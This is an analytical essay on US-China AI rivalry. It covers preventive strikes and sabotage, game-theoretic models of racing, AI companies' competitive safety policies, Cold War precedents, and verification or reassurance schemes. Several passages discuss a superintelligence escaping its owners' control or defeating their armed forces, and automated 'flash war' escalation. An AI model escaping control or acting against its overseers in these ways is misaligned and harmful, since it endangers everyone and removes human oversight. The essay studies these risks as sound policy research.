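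Rendall and colleagues expect most policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have seen it, which would make preventive war less likely and carelessness about safety more likely. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual and think using AI throughout the economy matters as much as having the best model. But policymakers' disbelief may not last. Rendall and colleagues think a country would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if its rival's leading AIs were evidently going through an intelligence explosion, and METR's findings at Anthropic have already made that idea harder to dismiss.

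One precedent cited for stopping a rival's AI programme is the Cuban missile crisis, but even then Kennedy chose a blockade over bombing. A president who feared China's AI would probably also look first for an option short of bombing, such as a cyberattack or cutting off China's supply of chips.

Delaney's figures are much higher than Burdette and Demelash's low probability of war, partly because Delaney counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage as well as missiles. Multiplying the probabilities of Delaney's first two claims gives a 42 per cent chance that China would take action that set American AI back by six months or more. One could therefore expect a good deal of sabotage and no war. It is harder to judge whether the countries involved could keep sabotage from leading to war, and nobody has tried.

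### AI programmes compared with nuclear reactors

Israel's strikes on reactors went best when the target country had one important site, could not replace it without foreign help and did not hit back. An AI programme does not meet the first condition. According to *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a bomb programme needs enrichment plants and gives off traces of radiation, whereas AI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which exist in dozens of places. Large data centres are easy to find, but it is much harder to find out which one is training the dangerous model.

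A rival's AI programme looks easiest to stop where it depends on foreign help. Neither the United States nor China can make the most advanced chips alone, since the United States depends on Taiwan and both depend on machines built in other countries. Syria similarly depended on North Korea for its reactor. But a government can exploit such dependence by refusing to sell, as France could have done with Iraq's reactor fuel. Effective chip controls would reduce the need for bombing, and bombing data centres would have little lasting effect if China learned to make its own chips.

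Retaliation is a far greater danger between China and the United States, which could each destroy the other's cities, than it was with Iraq and Syria, which did not hit back.

An attack might also create the programme it was meant to stop, as Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor may have done. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not yet set on racing to superintelligence, American sabotage would be likely to persuade its leaders to race.

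Attackers also face a timing problem. Kreps and Fuhrmann found that strikes delayed nuclear programmes when they came before the threat was imminent. An early attack on an AI programme would hit what looks like an ordinary business, with little proof that it was dangerous. Waiting for proof would mean attacking a rival that had already installed its chips and developed its algorithms, and might have AI systems helping to defend them.

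The gains from an attack would last only if the attacker could see what its rival did next. Delaney thinks a stand-off based on sabotage could last for years only if each country could check that the other was not secretly breaking out. But a country whose data centres had just been bombed would have the same reason as Iran to keep inspectors out.

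## Racing ahead on AI, by states and by companies

A government that cannot stop a rival's AI programme can still try to outpace it. Unlike an attack, racing doesn't require a list of targets or a decision about how much retaliation to risk. It also seems to avoid the worst feature of preventive war, since a country that builds faster kills no one and can change its mind later. Critics reply that racing may provoke a war anyway, and that the winner might lose control of the AI it has built.

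### The case for building faster

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the best case for racing before arguing against it. That case assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who controls it first, and that some other country is racing or will race. Under these assumptions, countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

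Two further arguments make racing seem less reckless. Slowing AI down could also slow safety work, because safety researchers learn more from powerful models than from weak ones, and powerful models may do some of the research themselves. Delay would also postpone the benefits of AGI, which could cure diseases and make people richer.

In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues for a faster race because it would shorten the uncertain period before AGI. She cites the Cold War crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other. She also expects AGI to help governments avoid war, because it could forecast how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and rivals with similar forecasts would misread each other less.

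The Cuban missile crisis, the worst of the period, is an awkward example for her. By October 1962 the missile gap had vanished, and both governments knew that the United States was far ahead. Historians usually count Khrushchev's wish to make up for the Soviet disadvantage among his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba, so knowing who was behind helped to cause the crisis.

Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results and the size of training runs. If AGI comes much sooner, as many people now expect, there would be less uncertainty for a race to remove. Racing also gives developers a reason to be secretive, and Kreps concedes that a state that is open while its rival is secretive may lose out.

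A faster race also creates a problem, because the same shift in power happens in less time, and under Powell's condition a sudden shift is more dangerous than a gradual one. If both countries advanced at the same pace, power would not shift and Kreps might be right, but countries race to get ahead.

Miles Brundage, in the same collection, treats speed itself as the danger. One of his examples is a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before any human understands it.

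### Whether a race invites an attack

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing to superintelligence makes sense only if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and governments understand this. The same assumptions count against racing, because if China understands the advantage, it must see an American project as a threat to its survival, and so has a reason to attack before the project succeeds.

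Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might race without a serious risk of war, and find a problem with each. If China had not grasped what is at stake, there would be no Chinese project to beat. If the United States tried to hide its work, its data centres, electricity use and the movements of its researchers would probably give it away. If China expected to win, the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Theft does not solve the problem either, because China can keep up if it can steal American research, and may see force as its only option if it cannot.

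The argument for racing also gives the rival a reason to attack, but that doesn't mean the rival would, because attacking requires more confidence in the threat than racing does. A government that saw a one in five chance of becoming defenceless might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on catching up, yet still think that chance too small to justify bombing a nuclear power.

Some advocates of an American lead worsen the fear by describing their goal openly. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei wanted democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991". A Chinese planner who took those words seriously would conclude that a successful American project would leave China permanently weaker.

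### Dangers the winner would face

A country that builds superintelligence a year early may well raise the chance that the system escapes its control, so it could win the race and still be ruined. Starting a preventive war a year early does not carry this risk, because the weapons the attacker uses against its rival stay under its command.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI could give one country a decisive military lead, as the case for racing assumes, losing control of it would be both more likely and more harmful. An AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat those of its owner. Only a very sudden leap in ability would create such a lead, since rivals could keep up with gradual improvement, and a sudden leap would leave the least time to learn how to control the system.

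Safety research needs powerful models, as advocates of racing argue, but it also needs time with them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI improves twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to use each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. Much safety work also consists of testing whether a system is too dangerous to develop further, and these tests are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop.

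Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners could endanger the democracy they wanted to protect. Whoever ran it, perhaps one company's managers or a few officials, would have as great an advantage over the rest of the country as over foreign armies. A secret crash programme would give Congress and the courts little chance to set limits in advance.

### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

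Most people would expect a big enough danger to slow a race down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may make no difference. In the model, two states decide whether to deploy AGI. V is the value of AGI, π is the probability that it is safe, D is what each state would lose in a catastrophe, I is the cost of deployment, and S is the share of the benefits that goes to the state that comes second. The state that deploys first can expect

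(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the other state can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, because an AI that escaped control would harm both states whichever one built it. The loss therefore cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. As long as S is below a half, going first is better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), whatever the value of D.

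Suppose that AGI is 80 per cent likely to be safe, each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe, deployment costs 10, and the first state to deploy gets all of AGI's value. If AGI is worth 20, going first brings an average of 16 − 20 − 10 = −14, while going second brings −20. Both states would be better off if neither deployed AGI, but each would rather go first than second. The first state gains on average only if AGI is worth more than 37.5, but it will deploy if AGI is worth more than 12.5, because going first is then better than going second. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If each state would lose 200 in a catastrophe, the upper value rises to 62.5 and the lower one stays the same, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

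The result assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy AGI at the same risk. If the rival would instead deploy with probability r, waiting has an expected payoff of −20r, and going first, at −14, is better only if r is above 70 per cent. If a catastrophe has a payoff of −200, r has to be above 85 per cent. The size of the danger therefore matters to a state unless it is certain that its rival will deploy.

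Sharing the benefits of AGI reduces the pressure to rush because it makes coming second less bad. In the same example, if the second state could count on 40 per cent of the benefits, neither would gain by going first until AGI was worth 62.5, which is also the point at which the two states together expect to gain. With an equal split, neither would have any reason to go first. However, the state that promised to share would be dominant by the time it had to do so, so its promise would be no more credible than the rising state's promise in Fearon's model. The rival would have more reason to trust a share it received in advance, such as chips or access to models.

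Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while both states are far from AGI. Near the end, it could intensify the race, because a state that saw its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system.

### When both countries could hold back

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, assume that the danger comes from hurrying. Two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either country has accelerated, both lose c. The chance that a country at the normal pace beats one that accelerates is x. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

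(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by being the only one to accelerate. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, that gain is 24. If c is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and each ends up with an average of 50 instead of the 60 it would have had if neither had accelerated. If c is 30, a country that expects its rival to keep to the normal pace does better by doing the same. But both countries might still accelerate, because if either expects the other to do so, it expects the shared loss anyway and accelerating won't add to it.

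Greater danger can therefore lead to restraint in the RAND model but not in Tan's. Tan explains that the RAND researchers study the choice of whether to start racing, whereas the suicide region arises once a race has begun and each state assumes its rival will deploy. Which model fits the United States and China depends on whether either country could still persuade the other that it would hold back.

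Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each one. Until it does, the countries earn something from ordinary progress in AI. With c at 10, accelerating alone gains a country 14 if AGI arrives in that round. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, then to offset this gain, a country must earn about 1.6 more per round from ordinary progress at the normal pace than it would by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must earn 14 more. So restraint is easiest to sustain while AGI looks distant, which is also when governments have the least interest in negotiating over it. But countries may earn less at the normal pace, since faster development brings products to market sooner.

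Repeated play helps in some models but makes the rivalry worse in Root's, where mutual sabotage is the stable outcome even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

Much of the disagreement about racing arises because writers rank four outcomes differently. The table gives the value of each outcome to one country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the values matters, not the exact numbers.

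| | Neither races | Only this country races | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| The same, after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objections | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing because it is dangerous and the winner may not achieve dominance. With their payoffs, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but does better by racing if its rival races. Any doubt that the rival will hold back therefore favours racing. They answer that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race, and that the country can strengthen this effect through deterrence and agreements. With these payoffs, if the rival would hold back 20 per cent of the time when the country races, restraint is better only if it would lead the rival to hold back more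 than about 47 per cent of the time.

Katzke and Futerman call their version a trust dilemma, because each side wants to hold back if the other will. With their numbers, holding back is better if there is more than an 11 per cent chance that the rival will too. But this assumes that a country prefers mutual restraint to winning the race, and someone who thinks the dangers are small would disagree.

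They also show how a government that values survival above everything might still choose to race. Suppose the United States thinks that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds one, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building one if the United States does not. If losing control and Chinese dominance would be equally bad, the United States builds. It would hold back if inspections could cut the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent, or if it thought losing control was more than twice as bad as Chinese dominance.

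Frelinger and Mueller advise the United States neither to race for AGI nor to hold it back. They recommend working to avoid disaster at whatever pace the technology develops, partly by preparing to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Such preparation would help whatever the rival did, but it would not remove the danger of losing control of AI.

### Why companies say they must stay at the frontier

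AI companies make a similar argument about each other. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that, to influence how AGI affects society, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". Anthropic describes its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers focused on safety to be at the frontier. Tan collects similar statements from company heads. Amodei has said that Anthropic must be at the frontier to "maximize leverage" over the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk founded xAI to correct what he saw as the faults of OpenAI and Google. Sam Altman presents American AGI as protection against authoritarian alternatives.

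These arguments work only if each company has judged its rivals correctly. Each claims to be a better steward than some competitor, but they cannot all be the most careful. Tan shows why this belief is dangerous. If a company thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's, the catastrophe no longer cancels out, and deploying first gains an extra D multiplied by the difference in safety. For example, if a company puts its own chance of a safe system at 90 per cent and its rival's at 80 per cent, and expects a loss of 100 from a catastrophe, the extra gain is 10. That covers the whole cost of deployment in the earlier example, so the company would deploy first even if AGI were otherwise worthless. The worse it expected the catastrophe to be, the more eager it would be to deploy first, and its rival might be reasoning in the same way.

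It is harder to say whether staying at the frontier brings influence. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied its precautions to the abilities of its models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within a year. Anthropic may deserve some of the credit, though governments were asking for such policies too. When Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown in September 2026, their standing got them worldwide attention, but they did not persuade Trump.

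Companies also have less to fear from coming second than states do. OpenAI stayed in business after DeepSeek caught up with its o1 model. Companies can't invade each other, and a losing company's employees can work for the winner. But a company that falls behind may quickly lose customers, investors and researchers, along with any influence that depended on them. This pressure is strong enough that, as Abraham and colleagues report, Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race.

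### Safety policies that depend on competitors

If companies could trust each other, they could all promise to be careful. Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that by 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did so. Anthropic explained in its policy at the time that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" in that case. This resembles the reasoning in Tan's model, where the danger doesn't affect the decision because a rival will cause it anyway. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its pledge to stop training models if it could not make them safe enough. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

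The reasoning is sound only if one more careless developer adds little danger. That might be true if an accident was already almost certain and would be equally bad whoever caused it. But if each careless company has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a second one raises the total from 10 per cent to 19 per cent. The RAND model leaves out this added risk because it sets the same loss whether one country accelerates or both do, which Abraham and colleagues list among its limitations.

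A company that promises to be careful as long as its competitors are can give them a reason to be careful too. But each company judges for itself whether a competitor has stopped being careful, and the least careful company can lead the others to drop their safeguards. If five companies each have an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping their safeguards, the chance that all five will is about 59 per cent.

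Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled this kind of competition as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, in which each team can skimp on safety to go faster. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Knowing more about each other's progress can also increase it.

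In the earlier example from Emery-Xu and colleagues' very similar model, two rivals that knew each other's capability had a 42 per cent chance of disaster. With five rivals, the chance rises to 67 per cent. With two rivals that each consider losing only half as bad as a disaster, it falls to 23 per cent. Reducing enmity can therefore matter as much as reducing the number of competitors.

*Racing to the precipice* assumes that every team keeps going until one wins. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms choose any speed at each moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research improves at a steady rate. If the danger is low, both firms racing is a stable outcome and they cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown, even if safety research advances almost as fast as the technology. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a model of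 this kind by Fudenberg and Koh, in which high risk rules out perpetual racing but hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to hold back. Unlike Tan's states, these firms can still respond to danger, because a firm that slows down does not simply leave its rival to cause the same catastrophe.

Some evidence suggests that competition has already weakened precautions. Brundage writes that recent documents on new models describe outside testing that lasted days or weeks, while two years earlier companies sometimes held a finished model back for months. He accepts that better procedures explain part of the change. In 2023 OpenAI promised a team working on the control of superintelligence a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. *Against racing to AGI* cites reports that the team never received that share, and OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

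### What can bind a company

Companies can make promises that a court will enforce, which states usually cannot. A company could sign a windfall clause, which would give its competitors or the public a legal claim to part of its profits if they became enormous. Tan also suggests that regulators could require developers to pay a deposit, refunded only if their system proved safe. In the earlier example, a deposit of 50 would double the value that AGI must reach before a company gains by going first, from 12.5 to 25. No deposit could cover the full cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller one would still reduce the incentive to rush.

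Companies may not be free to agree on a slower pace, because competition law restricts such deals. A government can solve this by imposing the same rule on all of them, so that no company has to trust another's promise. Rendall and colleagues note that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a country, but that this is much harder between states.

In June, Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that the US government had deliberately chosen not to regulate AI. In March, the White House had asked Congress not to create a new federal AI regulator. The government's centre for AI standards had a budget of $10 million, less than a top laboratory might pay one senior researcher. In May, Trump postponed an order on voluntary review of new models because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. He signed a weaker version on 2 June.

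The race between states gives companies an argument against rules that would slow their race with each other. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, says that AI rules would help China gain "global AI superiority". Ferguson reports that the fund raised more than $125 million in a year. The strength of its argument depends on how long a given rule would delay American companies. If Chinese models are about seven months behind, a safety test that delayed every American company's next model by two months would leave a lead of about five months. The test would not change which American company was ahead, so each would lose far less than if it had slowed down alone.

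## Peaceful power shifts and the means of reassurance

Racing, sabotage and war are all expensive, and anyone who recommends one of them has to believe that nothing cheaper would protect their country as well. Leading states have managed with something cheaper at least three times. In the 1890s Britain let the United States replace it as the strongest power in the Americas, and the United States later let the Soviet Union and then China build nuclear weapons.

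### Britain and the United States

In 1895 Britain and Venezuela disagreed about the border of British Guiana. Richard Olney, the American secretary of state, insisted on arbitration and wrote that the United States was "practically sovereign on this continent". The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, refused. In December President Grover Cleveland told Congress that the United States should decide the border itself and resist any British attempt to cross it. The Royal Navy was far stronger than the American fleet, but the American economy had overtaken Britain's. By 1900 the United States made about twice as much steel as Britain.

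Within a month the British cabinet chose to negotiate. The arbitrators gave Britain most of the disputed land in 1899, so it lost little in that dispute, but it made larger concessions afterward. In 1901 Britain gave up its treaty right to share control of any canal across Central America. Two years later a British judge sided with the Americans against Canada over the Alaskan border, and by 1906 the British army had left its last garrisons in Canada.

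In a 1902 letter, Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, regretted that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War, when it could have reduced the power of the United States. He added that "two such chances are not given to a nation". But intervening would have weakened the country that later came to Britain's aid in both world wars. Leaders who fear a rising state cannot know whether it will become an enemy.

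No treaty bound the Americans to restraint. The two governments signed a general arbitration treaty in 1897, but it fell three votes short in the US Senate. Britain gave way because it thought American ambitions stopped at the Western hemisphere, and because it had France, Russia and Germany to worry about. Each country could also threaten the other, since the Americans could have overrun Canada and the Royal Navy could have shelled American ports.

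Britain was lucky that its rival, the United States, was an ocean away, spoke the same language and wanted things Britain could spare. The disadvantage of yielding to the Americans became clear only in 1956, when American pressure forced Britain out of Suez. Britain did not treat Germany the same way. Theodore Roosevelt remarked in 1897 that if he were an Englishman he would "seize the first opportunity to crush the German Navy" (quoted in Silverstone 2003, *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?*). Britain instead built more ships than Germany and settled its quarrels with France and Russia, but war still broke out.

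### The United States and the Soviet bomb

General Leslie Groves of the Manhattan Project wrote in January 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. Many planners thought this way, according to the military historian Gentile, but they were often cryptic about it because Americans prided themselves on never striking first. Churchill, then leader of the opposition, was blunter in 1948, when he told the American ambassador that the West should order the Soviet Union out of Berlin and eastern Germany and threaten to raze its cities if it refused.

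The Soviet test of 1949 took Washington by surprise, so there was no obvious last chance to prevent it. Proposals for preventive war then became more public. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said that Americans should be willing to become "aggressors for peace". A few days later the head of the Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, boasted to a reporter that he could break up Russia's atomic bases in a week. The administration disowned Matthews, the Air Force suspended Anderson, and Truman said in a radio address that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators".

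The United States also had practical reasons to refuse preventive war. In May 1949 a committee had told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could have overrun Western Europe in reply. By June 1950 the Americans had nearly 300 bombs, and the Soviet Union could reach the United States with a bomb only by one-way flights or smuggling. Even so, NSC-68, a secret strategy paper written that spring by a team under the State Department's Paul Nitze, advised against preventive war. Nitze thought the chance of war was "considerably greater" than it had been the previous autumn, according to the chapter *NSC-68* in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, but his remedy was to rearm.

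Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) showed how common preventive thinking was in Washington in these years. He argues that the shifting balance affected how much risk officials would take. In 1950 they avoided a showdown because they thought American forces were too weak, and by 1953, after rearming, they were more willing to threaten escalation in Korea. Like Ismay in 1938, the officials of 1950 believed they would be better placed to fight later, even though the rival was also growing stronger.

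The case for preventive war came up again under Eisenhower. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs raised the possibility of deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet Union had a large stock of hydrogen bombs. General Matthew Ridgway, the head of the army, objected that this would betray the country's principles. Eisenhower asked his officers what they would do with a victory that left ruins from the Elbe to Vladivostok, and at the end of the year his government formally rejected preventive war. He had kept some room for manoeuvre, though, by asking in 1953 that a draft policy drop its flat ban on aggressive action against Soviet-bloc territory.

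Moral objections to preventive war were real, but they would have been a weak restraint in 1950 had the generals been able to promise a quick and easy victory. Cordell Hull, Franklin Roosevelt's secretary of state, said that democracies start preventive attacks only "with great difficulty". To test this, Silverstone examined the 2002 debate over Iraq. The lack of an imminent threat was the main reason opponents gave for voting against war, but 77 per cent of the Senate and 69 per cent of the House voted to authorise it. Most Americans disliked preventive war in the abstract, but many supported it once they linked Iraq with terrorism.

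The United States and a nuclear-armed Soviet Union avoided war with each other, but American military spending roughly tripled after 1950, Eastern Europe remained under Soviet control until 1989, and the two countries came close to war over Cuba. The absence of a nuclear war does not prove that the danger was small. If the risk was 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for forty years was about 67 per cent. If the risk was a tenth of that, the chance was about 96 per cent. Peace was likely at either level of risk, so it is only weak evidence about which figure is closer to the truth.

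### China's first bomb

Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb more than most of his advisers did. Mao Zedong had said that socialism would survive a nuclear war that killed half of humanity, and China had broken with the more cautious Khrushchev. In July 1963 Averell Harriman was in Moscow negotiating a nuclear test ban. Kennedy asked him to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's programme or let the United States do so, but Khrushchev was not interested.

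In 2000, William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson used declassified records to reconstruct what followed. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a few Chinese bombs would change little, because China could not use them without inviting its own destruction. He also doubted that the Americans could find every important site. On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one a month later. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb from a reactor at Baotou, but China had used uranium enriched at Lanzhou, so a raid on Baotou alone would have missed the source of the bomb's fuel.

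In 1969, after fighting China on their shared border, the Soviet Union in turn asked how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites, and the Americans discouraged the idea. Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, and China became a partner against Moscow. Waiting had a drawback here too, though it took half a century to appear. China now has about 600 warheads, which would make any war over Taiwan far more dangerous for the United States.

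Chance played a part. Khrushchev might have said yes in 1963, and Lyndon Johnson was running for election in 1964 as the candidate less likely to start a war. But Robert Johnson's argument did not depend on chance. He had asked what China could do with the weapon as well as whether it would get one.

### What made waiting bearable

In all three cases the leading state could tolerate the commitment problem because losing its lead did not leave it defenceless. The United States kept far more bombs than the Soviet Union throughout the 1950s, and later both countries had weapons that could survive a first strike. China's few bombs never threatened America's ability to retaliate. Britain had no such protection, but nobody expected the Americans to invade it.

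Allies helped keep these power shifts peaceful. Britain gained a friend it would need against Germany. The North Atlantic alliance, founded in 1949, made it harder for the Soviet Union to use its new weapons to gain territory, and Western Europeans, who would have suffered most from a preventive war, had reason to argue against one. But allies can also encourage preventive war, as Taiwan's government did in 1963 when it offered to help attack China's nuclear sites.

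Arms limits and inspections did much less to keep these shifts peaceful, because most of them came afterwards. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but it would have kept its bombs until inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the two countries never agreed. They banned all but underground nuclear tests in 1963 and limited missile launchers in 1972, when each could already destroy the other. Inspectors did not watch missiles being destroyed until the late 1980s. Countries that tried to sign an AI agreement while one of them still had a lead would be attempting something that failed in 1946.

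### Promising not to use a lead

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince China and others that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as states, or "trample" them. In their account, partial reassurance can be enough. Suppose China thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, an 80 per cent chance that the United States would get there first, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then trample China. Multiplied together, these give a 32 per cent chance of being trampled. If attacking American AI would remove that threat but carry a 20 per cent chance of ruin, China would attack. If reassurance lowered the third estimate from 50 to 30 per cent, the overall risk would fall to 19 per cent, and China would do better to wait. If China were sure of the first two points, the third estimate would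 have to fall below 20 per cent.

Lowering that figure is difficult. American statements and conduct today may reveal little about how the country would behave with overwhelming power, and the people in charge will change. Making sacrifices to show peaceful intent does not solve this, because an aggressive government would make the same sacrifices. It gains more than a peaceful one from being left alone until it has won.

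Penalties that fall only on a government that breaks its word are more promising. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. Canada was a hostage of roughly this kind in the 1890s. The hostage must be worth more to a government than what it would gain by breaking its promise. If domination were worth 40 units more to American leaders than keeping their promise, they would need to have more than 40 units at stake. If AI then made the economy and the gains from domination ten times larger, the stake would have to exceed 400. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the stake as the economy grows. An aggressive United States might also retake the chips, though it would then have to attack two countries at once.

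They also consider building AI systems that refuse to help trample another country. China would need to know that every system it could see had this limit, and that the United States had no hidden system without it. The limit would also have to survive as each generation of AI helped design the next. A technique that could make an AI's behaviour this permanent would be dangerous, because it could prevent developers from correcting a mistake or let someone lock in bad principles.

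A law requiring Congress to approve any first strike would be easier to introduce, and would at least make breaking a promise more politically damaging at home. But the Trump administration held that it needed no such approval to bomb Iran in 2025, and Chinese officials will have noticed. Patell and Guest do not think any one measure would be enough, and present restraint as an option worth comparing with others. Britain had watched the United States for a century before it trusted that American ambitions were limited, and China would have to make the same judgement about a country with powers that no state has ever had.

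### Making an attack pointless

Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* relies less on promises. Its plan, Resilient Equilibrium, begins with a formal pledge by each country not to attack the other's AI programme. It adds better intelligence about rivals, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and a large effort to protect data centres, infrastructure and the public. The aim is an AI equivalent of the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

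This resembles what worked with the Soviet Union, since the pledge matters less than the protection behind it. It also has the same weakness, which is that the protection can come too late. Secure retaliatory forces took over a decade to build, and the most dangerous proposals in Washington came before they existed. If AI advances less gradually than Mazarr expects, countries would need the protection in place before a sudden advance. His call to keep investing is also ambiguous, because investment that Americans see as keeping pace could look to Beijing like a race for dominance.

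AGI Rideout, the strategy proposed by Frelinger and Mueller, also draws on what stabilised the Cold War. Its great advantage is that a country can begin alone. It requires neither inspectors nor trust in a rival. Protecting a data centre does not threaten anyone, as Mueller notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, although weapons designed to counter a rival's AI might.

Mueller also sees a conflict between protection and reassurance. Chips that China could destroy if the Americans misbehaved are reassuring because they are vulnerable, while Rideout aims to make the AI industry hard to destroy. A government should choose protection if it mainly fears attack, and leave something exposed if it mainly fears frightening its rival. It could also do both, protecting ordinary computing well and keeping the most dangerous projects where its rival could destroy them. Mueller adds that foreign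 governments believe actions over words, so an all-out race would undermine any reassurance offered alongside it.

### Agreeing on limits

Vaynman and Volpe, in the same collection, think traditional arms control will fail for AI. Inspectors would have to see so much of a country's software and data that they would learn its military and commercial secrets. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem because the power stations they visit reveal little about tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose civilian and military uses are widespread and hard to tell apart.

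One proposal is for the leading states and companies to form a cartel that would make military AI look different from civilian AI, for instance with built-in digital markers, special chips or separate networks. Policy has created such differences before. In the early 1960s the superpowers launched missiles and space rockets from similar sites, but later they put missiles in hardened silos and kept space rockets on open pads, which made the two easy to tell apart. Companies might join the cartel to avoid losing customers, just as American chemical firms accepted the ban on chemical weapons partly because exclusion could have cost them $600 million a year in sales.

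This could make ordinary military competition less secretive, but it would not stop a race to superintelligence, which could run entirely on civilian systems. Vaynman and Volpe also say that their cartel depends on no one gaining a massive advantage by being first. People who accept the act-early argument believe the first mover would gain such an advantage, so the proposal is most workable if that argument is wrong.

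Plan A is a more ambitious proposal, published in July 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project. It is a recommendation in the form of a story. The United States and China agree to what Axios' *First look* (2026) calls a "verified slowdown", which stretches the last stage of AI development from a single year to about a decade. Companies in several countries advance together under a ceiling that both governments raise at the same time. They pause in the mid-2030s, when their systems roughly match the best human experts, use those systems to work out how to control stronger ones, and reach superintelligence around 2040.

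Both countries would first track down existing chips through sales records and take joint control of the supply of new ones, which only a few factories make. They would then move the chips into data centres open to inspection by the other side. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the project, reports an estimate that this would locate 98.5 per cent of all chips. The arms treaties of 1972 similarly limited launchers because satellites could count them. Plan A also addresses the secrecy that worries Vaynman and Volpe. It would keep customers' conversations private but publish the research from the largest training centres, leaving few secrets for inspectors to steal.

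If the deal collapsed, both countries would have many more chips than when they signed it, and the race would resume faster than before. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) describes Kokotajlo's proposal to make the new chips easy to destroy. Each side would hold switches that could disable the other's chips, or would build its data centres where the other could reach them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Each would need to be sure that both sets of chips would be lost together, because otherwise the side that used its switches first would gain an advantage.

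### Cheating, collapse and delay

Verification has to be much better when the gain from cheating is large. If a state would gain 10 units by cheating undetected and lose 5 if caught, cheating is worthwhile when the chance of being caught is below 67 per cent. If the gain were 100 units, that threshold would rise to 95 per cent. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then enlarged its secret programme. In both biology and AI, verification good enough to deter cheating is hard to achieve.

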